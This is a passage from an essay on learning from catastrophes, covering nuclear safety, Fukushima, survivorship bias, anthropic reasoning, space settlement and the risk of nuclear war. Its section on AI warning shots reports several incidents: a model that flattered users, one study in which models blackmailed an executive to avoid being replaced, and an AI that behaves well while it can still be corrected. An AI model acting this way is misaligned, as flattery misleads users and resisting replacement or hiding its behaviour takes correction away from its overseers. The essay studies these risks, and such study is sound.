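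American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. If the rate had stayed at one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be about 2%. If it had been one per 4,000 all along, the chance would be 37%, so luck could explain the record. INPO also doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government tightened its own rules after the accident.

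Mutual inspection also missed some serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near-miss in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The government's response was also uneven. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) complained that some safety issues the regulator called high priority had gone unresolved for nearly 20 years.

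The next generation of nuclear companies may not keep up the arrangement. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join INPO, although every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. The startups' founders were not nuclear executives during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

### Different lessons from Fukushima

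On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out its backup power, and three reactors melted down. There had been a warning in 1999, when a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. France improved its plants' flood defences afterwards, but Fukushima's remained inadequate.

Governments all watched the same accident and drew very different conclusions.

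| Country | Response to Fukushima | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Shut eight reactors and set 2022 as the deadline for closing the rest | Closed the last three in April 2023 |
| Japan | Had stopped every reactor by May 2012 and set up a new regulator | Began restarting reactors in 2015 and dropped its goal of relying on them as little as possible in 2025 |
| Italy | Voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011 | The government approved a draft law to allow it in 2025 |
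| Switzerland | The government decided against new reactors in 2011, and voters approved a ban in 2017 | The government proposed lifting the ban in 2025 |
| China | Stopped approving new plants | Resumed approvals in 2012 |
| United States | Ordered plants to install more backup equipment | Dropped a proposed requirement to protect plants against updated flood and earthquake estimates in 2019 |

Germany faces no comparable tsunami, and only months before the Fukushima accident its government had extended the lives of its reactors. Chancellor Angela Merkel said the accident had changed her mind because it happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. In effect, Germany decided that people can't run reactors safely enough, while American regulators, who concentrated on the loss of backup power, decided that reactors need better emergency equipment.

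Abandoning a technology is not always safer. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced some of the lost electricity. Those deaths attract far less attention than a meltdown, so a government that learns mainly from spectacular accidents may choose a more harmful alternative.

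The reversals had more to do with energy prices, climate targets and fear of depending on Russian gas than with new evidence about reactor accidents. In January 2026 TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster.

### When each safe experiment invites the next

People learn slowly from disasters if they also learn from the absence of disasters. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models a series of generations that each live for two periods. When young, a generation decides whether to use a risky technology that benefits it privately. When old, it gains nothing from the technology but suffers if the next generation causes a catastrophe.

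Nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, each use has a chance λ of causing a catastrophe, which costs everyone alive 1. If p is the current belief that it is dangerous, one safe use lowers that belief to

p(1 − λ)/(1 − λp).

Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. After ten safe uses, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls below 10%, and the next use appears to carry only a 2% risk. But if the technology is dangerous, the risk is still 20%. A dangerous technology would get through ten uses without a disaster about 11% of the time.

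In Pitsuwan's model, a society uses the technology if p is below some threshold. Each safe use lowers p further, so a society that starts using it continues until a catastrophe happens. If the technology is dangerous, a catastrophe takes five uses on average.

The threshold depends on what each generation expects the next to do. Let s be 0.05, and let people give losses in old age 90% of the weight of losses today. At p = 24%, using the technology brings a benefit of 0.05 and an expected immediate harm of 0.048. A selfish generation that ignored the future would go ahead. But if it looks ahead and a safe result would encourage its successors to try the technology, it expects a further loss of about 0.035 in old age, so it holds back.

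The opposite can happen if the next generation will use the technology anyway. At p = 28%, the expected immediate harm is 0.056, which is more than the benefit. But the generation's total expected loss is 0.046 if it goes ahead and 0.050 if it holds back. Going ahead is better because the generation gets the benefit and, if a catastrophe happens now, its successors will stop. The same society can therefore be too cautious or too reckless, depending on what people expect.

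In the basic model, the first disaster does only temporary damage and convinces everyone at once, which is optimistic. Pitsuwan also considers irreversible catastrophes, which leave no chance to use the lesson. The model also keeps λ constant. If each generation used a more powerful version of the technology, past safety would be even weaker evidence about the next use.

### Will AI provide a warning shot?

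Some people hope that AI will produce a warning shot, an early failure large enough to alarm the world but small enough to survive. Incidents in 2025 and 2026 changed how companies and governments behaved, though mostly in narrow ways.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users excessively, and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. In August the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. In October California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and in November a rival, Character.AI, stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The victims were identifiable, the alleged cause was easy to understand, and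 competitors could see that the same thing might happen to them.

Other incidents had less effect. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Its developer, xAI, apologised, and within a week announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because users were making sexualised images of real people with it, and xAI restricted the feature. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its detection methods, and released a more capable model eleven days after the disclosure.

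None of these incidents caused a leading company to stop developing stronger systems. But none came close to a catastrophe, so they are weak tests of the warning-shot theory.

The best argument for expecting a warning is that small failures are usually much more common than large ones. If alarming but survivable failures happen at a rate of 20% a year and unrecoverable ones at 2%, a survivable one has a 91% chance of coming first. Weaker systems also come before stronger ones, and companies release them to millions of people, who find faults that testing missed. Three Mile Island suggests that an industry can reform itself quickly after a frightening enough accident.

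But an alarm is useful only if people act on it. If only one in four alarms leads to real reform, the chance that a reform comes before an unrecoverable failure drops from 91% to 71%. The reform also has to address the right danger. Developers can fix a fault without fixing its cause, or blame the user, as companies blame operators. A system that behaves well while people can still correct it might give no warning.

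An alarming event can also make a race faster. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world how destructive nuclear weapons were, and within two weeks Stalin had set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project. A government that sees an AI system do enormous damage might conclude that it needs a stronger one.

Researchers can try to use experiments to warn developers of a danger before it causes a disaster. In June 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company and gave them access to its email. When the emails revealed that the company planned to replace them, many models blackmailed an executive, and two did so in 96% of trials. Nobody was hurt, and other developers could examine the methods. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options and had seen no such behaviour in real use, so a developer that wanted to dismiss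 the result could easily do so.

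## Distance and space settlement as ways to contain disasters

Actors can learn from a disaster only if they survive it, and being far away can help them survive. Distance lowers the spillover fraction, σ, which widens the gap in hazard, (1 − σ)h, that favours the cautious. Distance protected prudent phages from greedier strains in distant wells, and some writers hope that settlements on other worlds would protect people in the same way.

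### Which dangers can cross space

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists dangers by how far they could spread. The table adapts part of that list.

| Danger | Possible reach | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter, volcanic eruption, asteroid impact | One planet | Smoke and dust stay in the planet's atmosphere |
| Pandemic | One planet, unless a ship carries it | A trip to Mars takes months, which works as a quarantine |
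| Exploding star | Several star systems | Radiation weakens with distance |
| Laser or particle beam | One target at a time | The attacker has to predict where the target will be |
| Self-replicating probes | The galaxy | Defences, if they work |
| Hostile AI | The galaxy | Settlements can refuse to run software from outside |
| Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state | Everything in its path, at the speed of light | Nothing, if it is possible at all |

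Even a beam of light is hard to aim between stars. The nearest star to the Sun is about four light years away, so an attacker there would see a target in our solar system as it was four years earlier, and the beam would take another four years to arrive. The attacker could easily calculate where a planet would be after those eight years, but a space station could have changed course.

Self-replicating probes are harder to escape. Such a probe would mine material around one star, build copies of itself and send them to other stars. The physicist Frank Tipler estimated that probes could fill the galaxy in 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) doubt that hostile probes could wipe out a civilization that had already spread across the galaxy. They argue that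 by the time the probes reached the far side, the colonies there would have had millions of years to improve their technology.

That reply holds only if the probes are slow. If they travelled at 99% of the speed of light, a colony ten light years away would have about five weeks between seeing the launch and meeting the probes, and one 100,000 light years away would have about a thousand years.

Stone guesses that there is a 75% chance that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilization, and an 80% chance that superintelligent AI could. A commenter on Stone's essay replies that most galaxy-scale dangers are either ones that settlements could defend against, such as probes, or ones that depend on shaky assumptions about physics. Stone expects attackers to have the advantage, but admits that this is a minority view.

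### How much protection more settlements give

Suppose that each of n settlements has a probability q of perishing in a given century. If the risks are independent, the chance that all of them perish in that century is qⁿ. Now add a probability c of a common cause, a disaster that destroys every settlement at once. The chance of losing everything becomes

c + (1 − c)qⁿ,

which never falls below c, however many settlements there are.

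The table uses q = 20%. The third column adds a common cause with a fixed 1% chance per century. In the last column, each settlement instead has a 0.1% chance per century of starting a disaster that destroys all of them.

| Settlements | All perish, independent risks only | With a fixed 1% common cause | If each settlement may start a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
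| 2 | 4% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.0% | 9.5% |

With a fixed common cause, the first few settlements provide nearly all the benefit. In the last column, five settlements are safest, and a hundred are more dangerous than two.

Stone's main objection to interstellar settlement is that the last column is closer to reality. If 100 million star systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of releasing something that destroyed the rest, civilization would have a 63% chance of ending within a thousand years. The objection holds only if there is at least one kind of disaster that no settlement can stop. If distant settlements can defend themselves, most of these accidents stay local and the second column is closer to the truth.

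The same problem could also harm distant settlements without crossing space if the settlers brought it with them, such as a flawed AI system that every settlement relied on.

### Self-sufficiency and resettlement

A colony that needs spare parts or medicine from Earth will die soon after Earth does. If Earth and one colony each have a 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing both in a century is 4% if the colony can survive without Earth and 20% if it can't. If the colony needs two centuries to become self-sufficient, Earth has a 36% chance of perishing before then.

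Stone, who favours patience, points out that almost no disaster confined to one planet would make Earth less habitable than Mars. People in a well-stocked shelter on Earth would still have air, water and normal gravity after a nuclear war. A shelter could provide some of the same protection as a Mars settlement much sooner, though not against anything that searched for survivors.

Survivors also have to resettle the places that others lose. If ten settlements each face an independent 20% risk of destruction per century and nobody replaces the ones that perish, there is an even chance that at least one will survive for about 1,200 years. If the survivors refill every empty site at the end of each century, that time rises to about 680 million years. Adding a 1% risk per century of a disaster that destroys all ten at once cuts it to 6,900 years.

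Wright and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole star systems. A self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars could repopulate Earth after a disaster. Once there are colonies around other stars, expansion can continue without Earth, as long as settlements launch successful colony ships more often than they die out.

A settlement may also recover by itself. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulate ten futures for civilization over 1,000 years. Each civilization uses up a stock of resources, collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, and restarts after a dormant period with a fraction of its original stock. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. The rate of resource use and the fraction recovered usually mattered most.

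One of these futures starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After each collapse, it lies dormant for a century and recovers only 60 units, enough for 24 more years. Civilization is active for 38% of the millennium. If it recovered 80% of its original stock each time, that would rise to about 70%. The numbers are assumptions, as Blanco and colleagues acknowledge, and some are odd. This future is meant to represent a society with a low environmental impact, yet it has the highest rate of resource use of all ten. Still, the model shows why stored seeds and technical knowledge could be as useful as a second planet against collapses that leave survivors.

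### Whether fast-growing civilizations must collapse

A civilization whose colonies founded further colonies could cross the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, yet nobody has seen any sign of such a civilization. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain. In that case, fast growth is the reckless policy, and civilizations that pursue it are eliminated when they exhaust their resources and collapse. Those that grow slowly may last but have not had time to fill the galaxy, so the sky would look empty either way.

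Haqq-Misra and Baum draw their evidence from human societies. They cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as a people who did not expand exponentially, and Easter Island as a society that collapsed after depleting its resources. The Easter Island example now looks weaker, because a 2024 study of ancient islanders' DNA found no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived. Haqq-Misra and Baum allow that the limit to growth might lie far beyond a single planet. They think the lack of any sign of alien civilizations makes it more likely, but not certain, that humanity must slow its growth to survive.

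Geometry does rule out endless exponential growth. Suppose a population grows at a rate γ and each region of space can support only so many people. The settled volume must then also grow at γ, and its radius R at γ/3, so the frontier moves outwards at γR/3. It reaches the speed of light when

R = 3c/γ,

where c now stands for the speed of light. At 1% growth a year, this happens at a radius of 300 light years, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across.

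But reaching a limit need not mean collapse. Von Hoerner's 1975 paper extended the population trend of the time, which would have reached infinity in 2026. Mullan and Haqq-Misra explain in *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) that birth rates fell instead. They still find the sustainability solution compelling because energy use keeps growing. If it grows by 2% to 2.6% a year, waste heat alone would warm Earth by about 12°C between 2290 and 2370, whatever non-solar source the energy came from.

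A slow-growing civilization has to stay slow in all its parts, because a "renegade" group with a slightly higher growth rate can soon outnumber everyone else. If 1% of a population grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest, it becomes the majority in about 460 years.

Wright and colleagues think the sustainability solution fails here. Following the astrophysicist Michael Hart, they criticise explanations that assume every culture of every species always behaves the same way, a mistake they call the monocultural fallacy. Colonies around different stars would be separate societies, because messages between them would take years and no ruler could enforce a common policy. A crash in one would not bring down the others. Wright and colleagues compare this to the first human migrations out of Africa, when individual tribes could exhaust their land while the number of tribes kept growing.

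Expansion also does not require fast growth. In one deliberately slow example, every settlement launches one ship per 10,000 years, at about the speed of existing space probes and with a range of about 33 light years. The civilization still fills the galaxy in at most a billion years, because stars drift past one another and bring new destinations within range. For collapse to explain an empty galaxy, every fast-growing civilization would have to collapse before launching a single successful colony ship, and every lasting civilization would have to choose never to launch one.

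I find this reply convincing as an answer to the paradox, but less comforting for the settlers. Settlement could keep spreading even if nearly every colony destroyed itself, as long as each founded more than one successor first. The reply also depends on self-sufficient colonies being possible, and nobody has built one.

### Competition may favour staying hidden

Expansion could also be fatal if it exposes a civilization to hostile ones. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, written in 2005, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) suggests that civilizations may destroy or take over others that they notice. Habitable planets are far apart and hard to find, so the best defence may be to avoid attracting attention. After enough attacks, most surviving species would be inconspicuous, some because they chose to hide and others because they lacked the initiative to explore or lived in places nobody else wanted.

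Kent sees a problem with his own idea, because attackers reveal themselves too. Observers who see a conspicuous civilization suddenly go dark can infer that somebody dangerous is nearby. If fear of being seen deterred every attacker, conspicuous civilizations would be safe. He therefore expects a mixture of strategies, in which selection makes conspicuous species rarer without eliminating them all. Even a species that wanted only to hide might destroy a conspicuous neighbour to keep it from drawing predators to the area.

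Kent claims only that the idea is not entirely implausible compared with other answers to the Fermi paradox. If he is right, selection would favour restraint in broadcasting and expansion, which is different from care with dangerous technologies. A civilization could stay quiet and still run reckless experiments at home. Careful civilizations could also perish if their colonies were easy to see.

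### The case against settlement

The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney expects space settlement to create more danger than it removes. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he predicts that a solar system with many independent worlds would be highly prone to total war. Colonists would adapt to different environments, grow apart, and eventually become separate species. Earth would be at a disadvantage in such a war, partly because its strong gravity makes it an easy target.

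The colonies would also need technology for moving asteroids, and anyone could use it to aim one at a planet. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across, striking at 20 kilometres a second, would release about 75,000 megatons, more than ten times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. The book's description refers to weapons millions of times as destructive as those arsenals, but an asteroid that powerful would have to be tens of kilometres across and would be much harder to move.

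Deudney's six threats, reproduced in Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, include "restraint reversal" and "monster multiplication". AI is one example of the wider problem. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022) explains that people on Earth could not stop a distant colony from building a hostile AI system. Deudney recommends that humanity stay on Earth for at least the next few centuries.

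He also offers his own answer to the Fermi paradox, which is that perhaps some civilizations expanded and killed themselves, while the rest saw the danger and stayed at home. That would be a clear case of restraint helping civilizations survive, but Fenwick objects that wars usually have winners. Unless the fighting destroyed every side, the victors would still be expanding.

The philosopher Torres reaches a similar conclusion about much larger distances. Torres's 2018 paper, discussed in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), uses theories of war and international relations to argue that expansion into space could lead to catastrophic conflict and enormous suffering. The reasoning follows Hobbes, who thought that people without a common government live in fear of one another. Societies many light years apart could not share a government, and each might attack first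 because it could not tell what the others intended. Torres concludes that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable.

### Settlement as insurance

Defenders of settlement question whether these wars would happen. According to The Space Review, Deudney bases his forecast on 12 propositions from geopolitical theory. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023) objects that he says surprisingly little about research into the causes of war. Deaths in war have tended to decline as technology advanced, possibly because richer people take fewer risks and conquest is less profitable.

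Rendall notes in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. Distant settlements might have equally little reason to fight. But countries that rarely interact can still find out what weapons the other has, and Torres's argument depends on settlements not being able to.

Rendall also argues that only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. Some might last because they gave up modern technology. The argument for restraint is strongest in this setting, because there are many separate actors, plenty of time and no rival close enough to conquer the cautious. Rendall does not treat this as proof that people should settle space, since expansion could create worse dangers, and a future in which most settlements were miserable could be bad overall.

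*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls the Hobbesian picture largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The harm from delay depends on how dangerous Earth is. The risk that Earth perishes during a three-century wait is only 0.03% if the risk per century is 0.01%, but 49% if the risk per century is 20%. But a colony founded now would help only if it became self-sufficient within those three centuries and survived the same danger.

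Keeping everybody on Earth would require coercion that could itself become oppressive, a risk Fenwick thinks Deudney pays too little attention to. Stone instead proposes establishing a system of government before the first interstellar colonies and sending it with the settlers. It would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a galaxy-destroying technology, and Stone admits that this sounds authoritarian. Even if a colony ship launched in the next few decades, the plan might still be possible, because the ship would be slow enough for later ones to catch up.

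### Distance also protects the reckless

Settlements can reproduce, so reckless ones can spread even if they don't last. As in the earlier example of communities competing for empty sites, the cautious may still win in the end, though in space this could take a very long time. Suppose a cautious settlement founds a new one every 10,000 years when there are empty sites all around it, and lasts 100,000 years on average. A reckless settlement founds one every 1,000 years and lasts 5,000. At first the reckless multiply about nine times as fast. Once the reckless had filled the galaxy, the number of cautious settlements would double only about every 69,000 years.

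Distance also delays any attempt at control. If a colony 50 light years away starts building dangerous weapons, its neighbours see this 50 years later, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs another 500 years to get there. If a thousand such colonies each grow by 2% a year and run a 1% annual risk of destroying themselves, only about four are left after 550 years. The other 996 have destroyed themselves without harming anyone else. But each of the four survivors is about 54,000 times its original size and has had more than five centuries to prepare for the fleet.

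## What a record of survival can and cannot show

A visitor who met only the four surviving colonies in the last example might think they had lasted so long because they were cautious, even though they had taken the same risks as the 996 that destroyed themselves.

### The survivor calculation

Suppose half of all actors have a hazard rate of 2% a year and the other half 0.2%, and every catastrophe is local. After 80 years, 20% of the reckless actors and 85% of the cautious ones are still alive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a given survivor is cautious:

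(0.5 × 0.852)/(0.5 × 0.852 + 0.5 × 0.202) = 81%.

Surviving for 80 years multiplies the odds that an actor is cautious by 4.2, whatever the starting odds. If one actor in ten was cautious at the start, a survivor has only a 32% chance of being cautious. If half were cautious, an actor has to survive for about 164 years before an observer can be 95% sure that it is cautious.

If every disaster is shared, a surviving world contains the same actors it started with, half of them reckless, so the chance that a given survivor is cautious stays at 50%. With a spillover fraction of one half, that chance rises to about 67%.

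Survival is still evidence about the total risk in such a world. With five actors of each kind, the combined hazard would be 11% a year, and the chance of surviving 80 years would be about one in 6,600. People who were still alive after 80 years should suspect that their world had fewer reckless actors than they had thought, or less dangerous ones. But they couldn't tell from survival alone which actors had been careful.

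### Missing failures and lasting luck

In 2003 the management researcher Jerker Denrell described how risky practices look better than they are when observers see too few of the failures. Suppose 100 firms try a bold strategy and 100 a cautious one. Half of the bold firms earn $10 million each, and the other half lose $20 million each and close. Every cautious firm earns $4 million. Bold firms lose an average of $5 million each, but a consultant who studies only the firms still in business will find that the bold ones earn two and a half times as much as the cautious ones.

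Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the most extreme performers need not be the most able. A ten-round game with equal numbers of steady and streaky players illustrates this. Steady players have a 70% chance of winning each round. Streaky players have a 50% chance of winning the first round and then repeat that result in every later round. About 95% of the players with ten wins are streaky, although steady players win more often on average. A player with eight wins must be steady, because streaky players win either every round or none.

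Elimination can produce the same effect. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates an industry of 50 firms. A firm's performance is its skill, which is either 1 or 0, plus its luck. In each period the worst-performing 10% close and new firms replace them. When luck follows a bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms keeps rising. When each firm keeps the same luck for life and extremely good luck is fairly common, the proportion rises at first and then falls back to nearly half. In that case, firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20.

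This happens because only firms with extreme performance last that long. The table shows the chance that a firm is skilled if its performance exceeds a given level.

| Performance above | Bell-curve luck | Luck with frequent extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

In the last column, a firm that performs above 10 almost certainly owes it to luck, and one point of skill makes little difference.

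If firms' luck is independent from one period to the next, selection works well even when extremes are common, because each period is a separate test. A state's luck also changes from crisis to crisis, but a lucky location may protect it for centuries. To learn caution from long-lived states, we would first need to know how much each owed to distance from its enemies. The claim that old civilizations must be peaceful is doubtful for the same reason, since an old one may have survived because its star is remote.

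### The anthropic shadow

People who study their own past can't find a catastrophe that killed everybody, because nobody would be left to find it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records therefore understate the danger of events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. "Anthropic" means that observers can only find themselves where observers can exist.

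In their example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity survives it one time in ten. Out of 1,000 planets in this position, 500 avoid the catastrophe. The other 500 suffer it, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets where anyone can study the past, and only 50 of those, or one in 11, have a catastrophe on record, while the true chance of one in two is 5.5 times as high.

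The deadlier an event is, the more a record of survival understates its risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records should give people no confidence about events that would certainly have wiped them out. Turchin (2022) adds in *A Pin and a Balloon* that if luck has held off a long-overdue catastrophe, an unexpectedly small human action might set it off.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning leaves out part of the evidence. People who survive on a dangerous planet will probably find few catastrophes in their past. But dangerous planets seldom have survivors, so someone who is alive and finds few past catastrophes probably lives on a safer planet.

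Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% on each of a million dangerous planets and one in 11 on each of a million safer planets. As before, people survive one eruption in ten. After 11 periods, people remain on about 391,000 of the safer planets and 1,400 of the dangerous ones. On a dangerous planet where people remain, the most likely number of past eruptions is one. Yet among all the planets where people remain and there has been exactly one eruption, the safer ones outnumber the dangerous ones by 72 to one. That ratio would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone. Once people know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from having survived them all.

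Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. Her existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth, so she could have discovered a fatal eruption there. If she finds none, she can reasonably conclude that such eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same history should reach the same conclusion, because being an Earthling rather than a Martian isn't evidence about how often such eruptions happen.

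Survivorship bias depends on how the researcher chose the sample. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that they reached 100. If the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. Choosing to study a state because it has lasted creates the same bias as seeking out centenarians.

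The dispute affects estimates of the natural risk of human extinction. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated this risk from humanity's age of about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. But they worried that the record would reveal little if a species needed a long, safe past before it could study its own history. Thomas answers that people learned about this need from biology and geology, and that the need, together with the fact that humans exist, implies that the past was long and safe, which is good evidence of a low risk.

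Thomas's argument depends on the disputed principle that people should normally match their beliefs to known chances without first considering how each outcome would change the number of people who exist. Two papers from 2026 also treat the existence of observers as evidence, but neither settles that dispute. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose using all of a person's evidence while allowing that it could have been different. They compare this to a computer simulation that may or may not produce living beings. If it produces any, it picks one at random and reports that being's details. If it produces none, it reports that instead. Because the simulation could have produced no one, learning that it produced someone is informative.

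*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but argues that this doesn't explain why there is any life at all. Brewer and colleagues still give selection effects a role, concluding that life's early appearance on Earth does not rule out life being very rare elsewhere.

### Eighty years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A large nuclear war would be a catastrophe for careful and reckless governments alike, so its absence can only help to show how dangerous the whole arrangement has been, not which governments were careful.

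If the yearly probability of nuclear war were 0.1%, the chance of 80 years without one would be 92%. At 1% a year it would be 45%, and at 5% it would be less than 2%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a probability as high as 5%, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one.

The best estimate depends heavily on what an observer believed beforehand. The table shows three possible starting beliefs.

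| Belief about the yearly probability before seeing the record | Average before | Average after 80 quiet years | Chance of another 80 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 0.2%, equally likely | 1.1% | 0.55% | 73% |
| Anything from 0 to 100%, all values equally likely | 50% | 1.2% | 50% |
| Between 0.001% and 10%, with each tenfold range equally likely | 1.1% | 0.19% | 89% |

The beliefs in the first and last rows start with the same average, but after 80 years without a nuclear war their averages differ almost threefold. The research organisation Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war at about 1.1% for any such war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. The 80-year record doesn't rule out either estimate.

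The anthropic shadow has less force here, even for people who accept it. As *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* points out, a nuclear war between the superpowers would have killed billions but left many survivors, who could also have studied their past. To correct for the shadow, one could weight each possible history by the number of people it would leave alive today. In the example with hazards of 2% and 0.2%, the chance that the lower one is right was 81% after 80 years. The correction lowers that to 73% if a past war would have halved today's population, and to 58% if it would have cut the population by nine-tenths. The chance returns to 50% only if nobody would have survived.

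In *Fermi's Paradox*, published a year before the shadow paper he co-wrote, Ćirković (2009) describes more than sixty years of survival as a "vague Bayesian argument" against the idea that civilizations tend to destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power. If they lasted 20 years on average after the discovery, fewer than 2% would last 80 years.

### What near-misses add

A year without war is less reassuring if war nearly broke out. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares 66 years of nuclear deterrence to a coin that has landed tails 66 times in a row, where heads would be nuclear war. The results alone leave the chance of heads uncertain, but the way the coin lands is also evidence. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was like a toss in which the coin teetered on its edge before landing tails.

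Hellman illustrates this approach with the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire. Its tyres had already failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the danger beforehand by combining the Concorde's record of burst tyres and punctured tanks with data from other aircraft on how often leaks cause fires and fires cause crashes.

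The same method can give a rough figure for nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If a crisis that dangerous happens once in 80 years, the risk of war from such crises alone is 0.4% to 0.6% a year. Hellman puts the total risk at roughly 1% a year. *What Are the Odds* (2018) applies Bayes' rule to three routes to war and also estimates that the probability is quite high.

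The peaceful endings of near-misses are also evidence of how dangerous they were. *Nuclear war anthropics* considers someone who would have given many of the near-misses a 25% chance of ending in war. If there had been ten such incidents, the chance of surviving them all would have been only 5.6%. If an observer had thought it equally likely that each incident carried a 25% risk or a 2.5% risk, ten peaceful endings would make the lower figure 93% likely to be right. At that lower risk, ten incidents in 80 years amount to about a 0.3% chance of war per year, compared with about 3% at the higher risk. A list of near-misses shows how often the world has started towards war, but the more of them that ended peacefully, the less dangerous the average incident is likely to have been.

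Historians disagree about how close individual incidents came to nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents, including the Second World War. It gives no probability estimate because some experts think many of the incidents came very close, while another argues that none has since 1945. If each of the 59 incidents other than the Second World War had carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through them all without one would have been about 5%.

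The evidence is uncertain even for one of the most famous incidents. In 1962 American ships dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Hellman considers a risk of around 25% reasonable if such reports are correct. In other accounts, Arkhipov helped to calm the captain, and the submarine never came close to firing.

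### The opposite error

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, credited the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis to "plain dumb luck", according to Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?*. Luck was probably part of it, and *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous. Still, not every long record of survival should be dismissed as luck. At a 1% yearly risk, the chance of surviving 80 years is about 45%, but the chance of surviving 800 years is only about one in 3,000, so an observer who saw an 800-year record should conclude that the risk had been lower than 1%.

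Luck can also work alongside other causes. Knopf (2024), in *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, lists three common explanations for nuclear peace besides luck: deterrence, the lack of situations in which nuclear weapons would be militarily useful, and a strong taboo against using them. He dismisses none of the four. What to expect next depends on which mattered most, because a taboo may last, while past good luck gives no protection in the next crisis.

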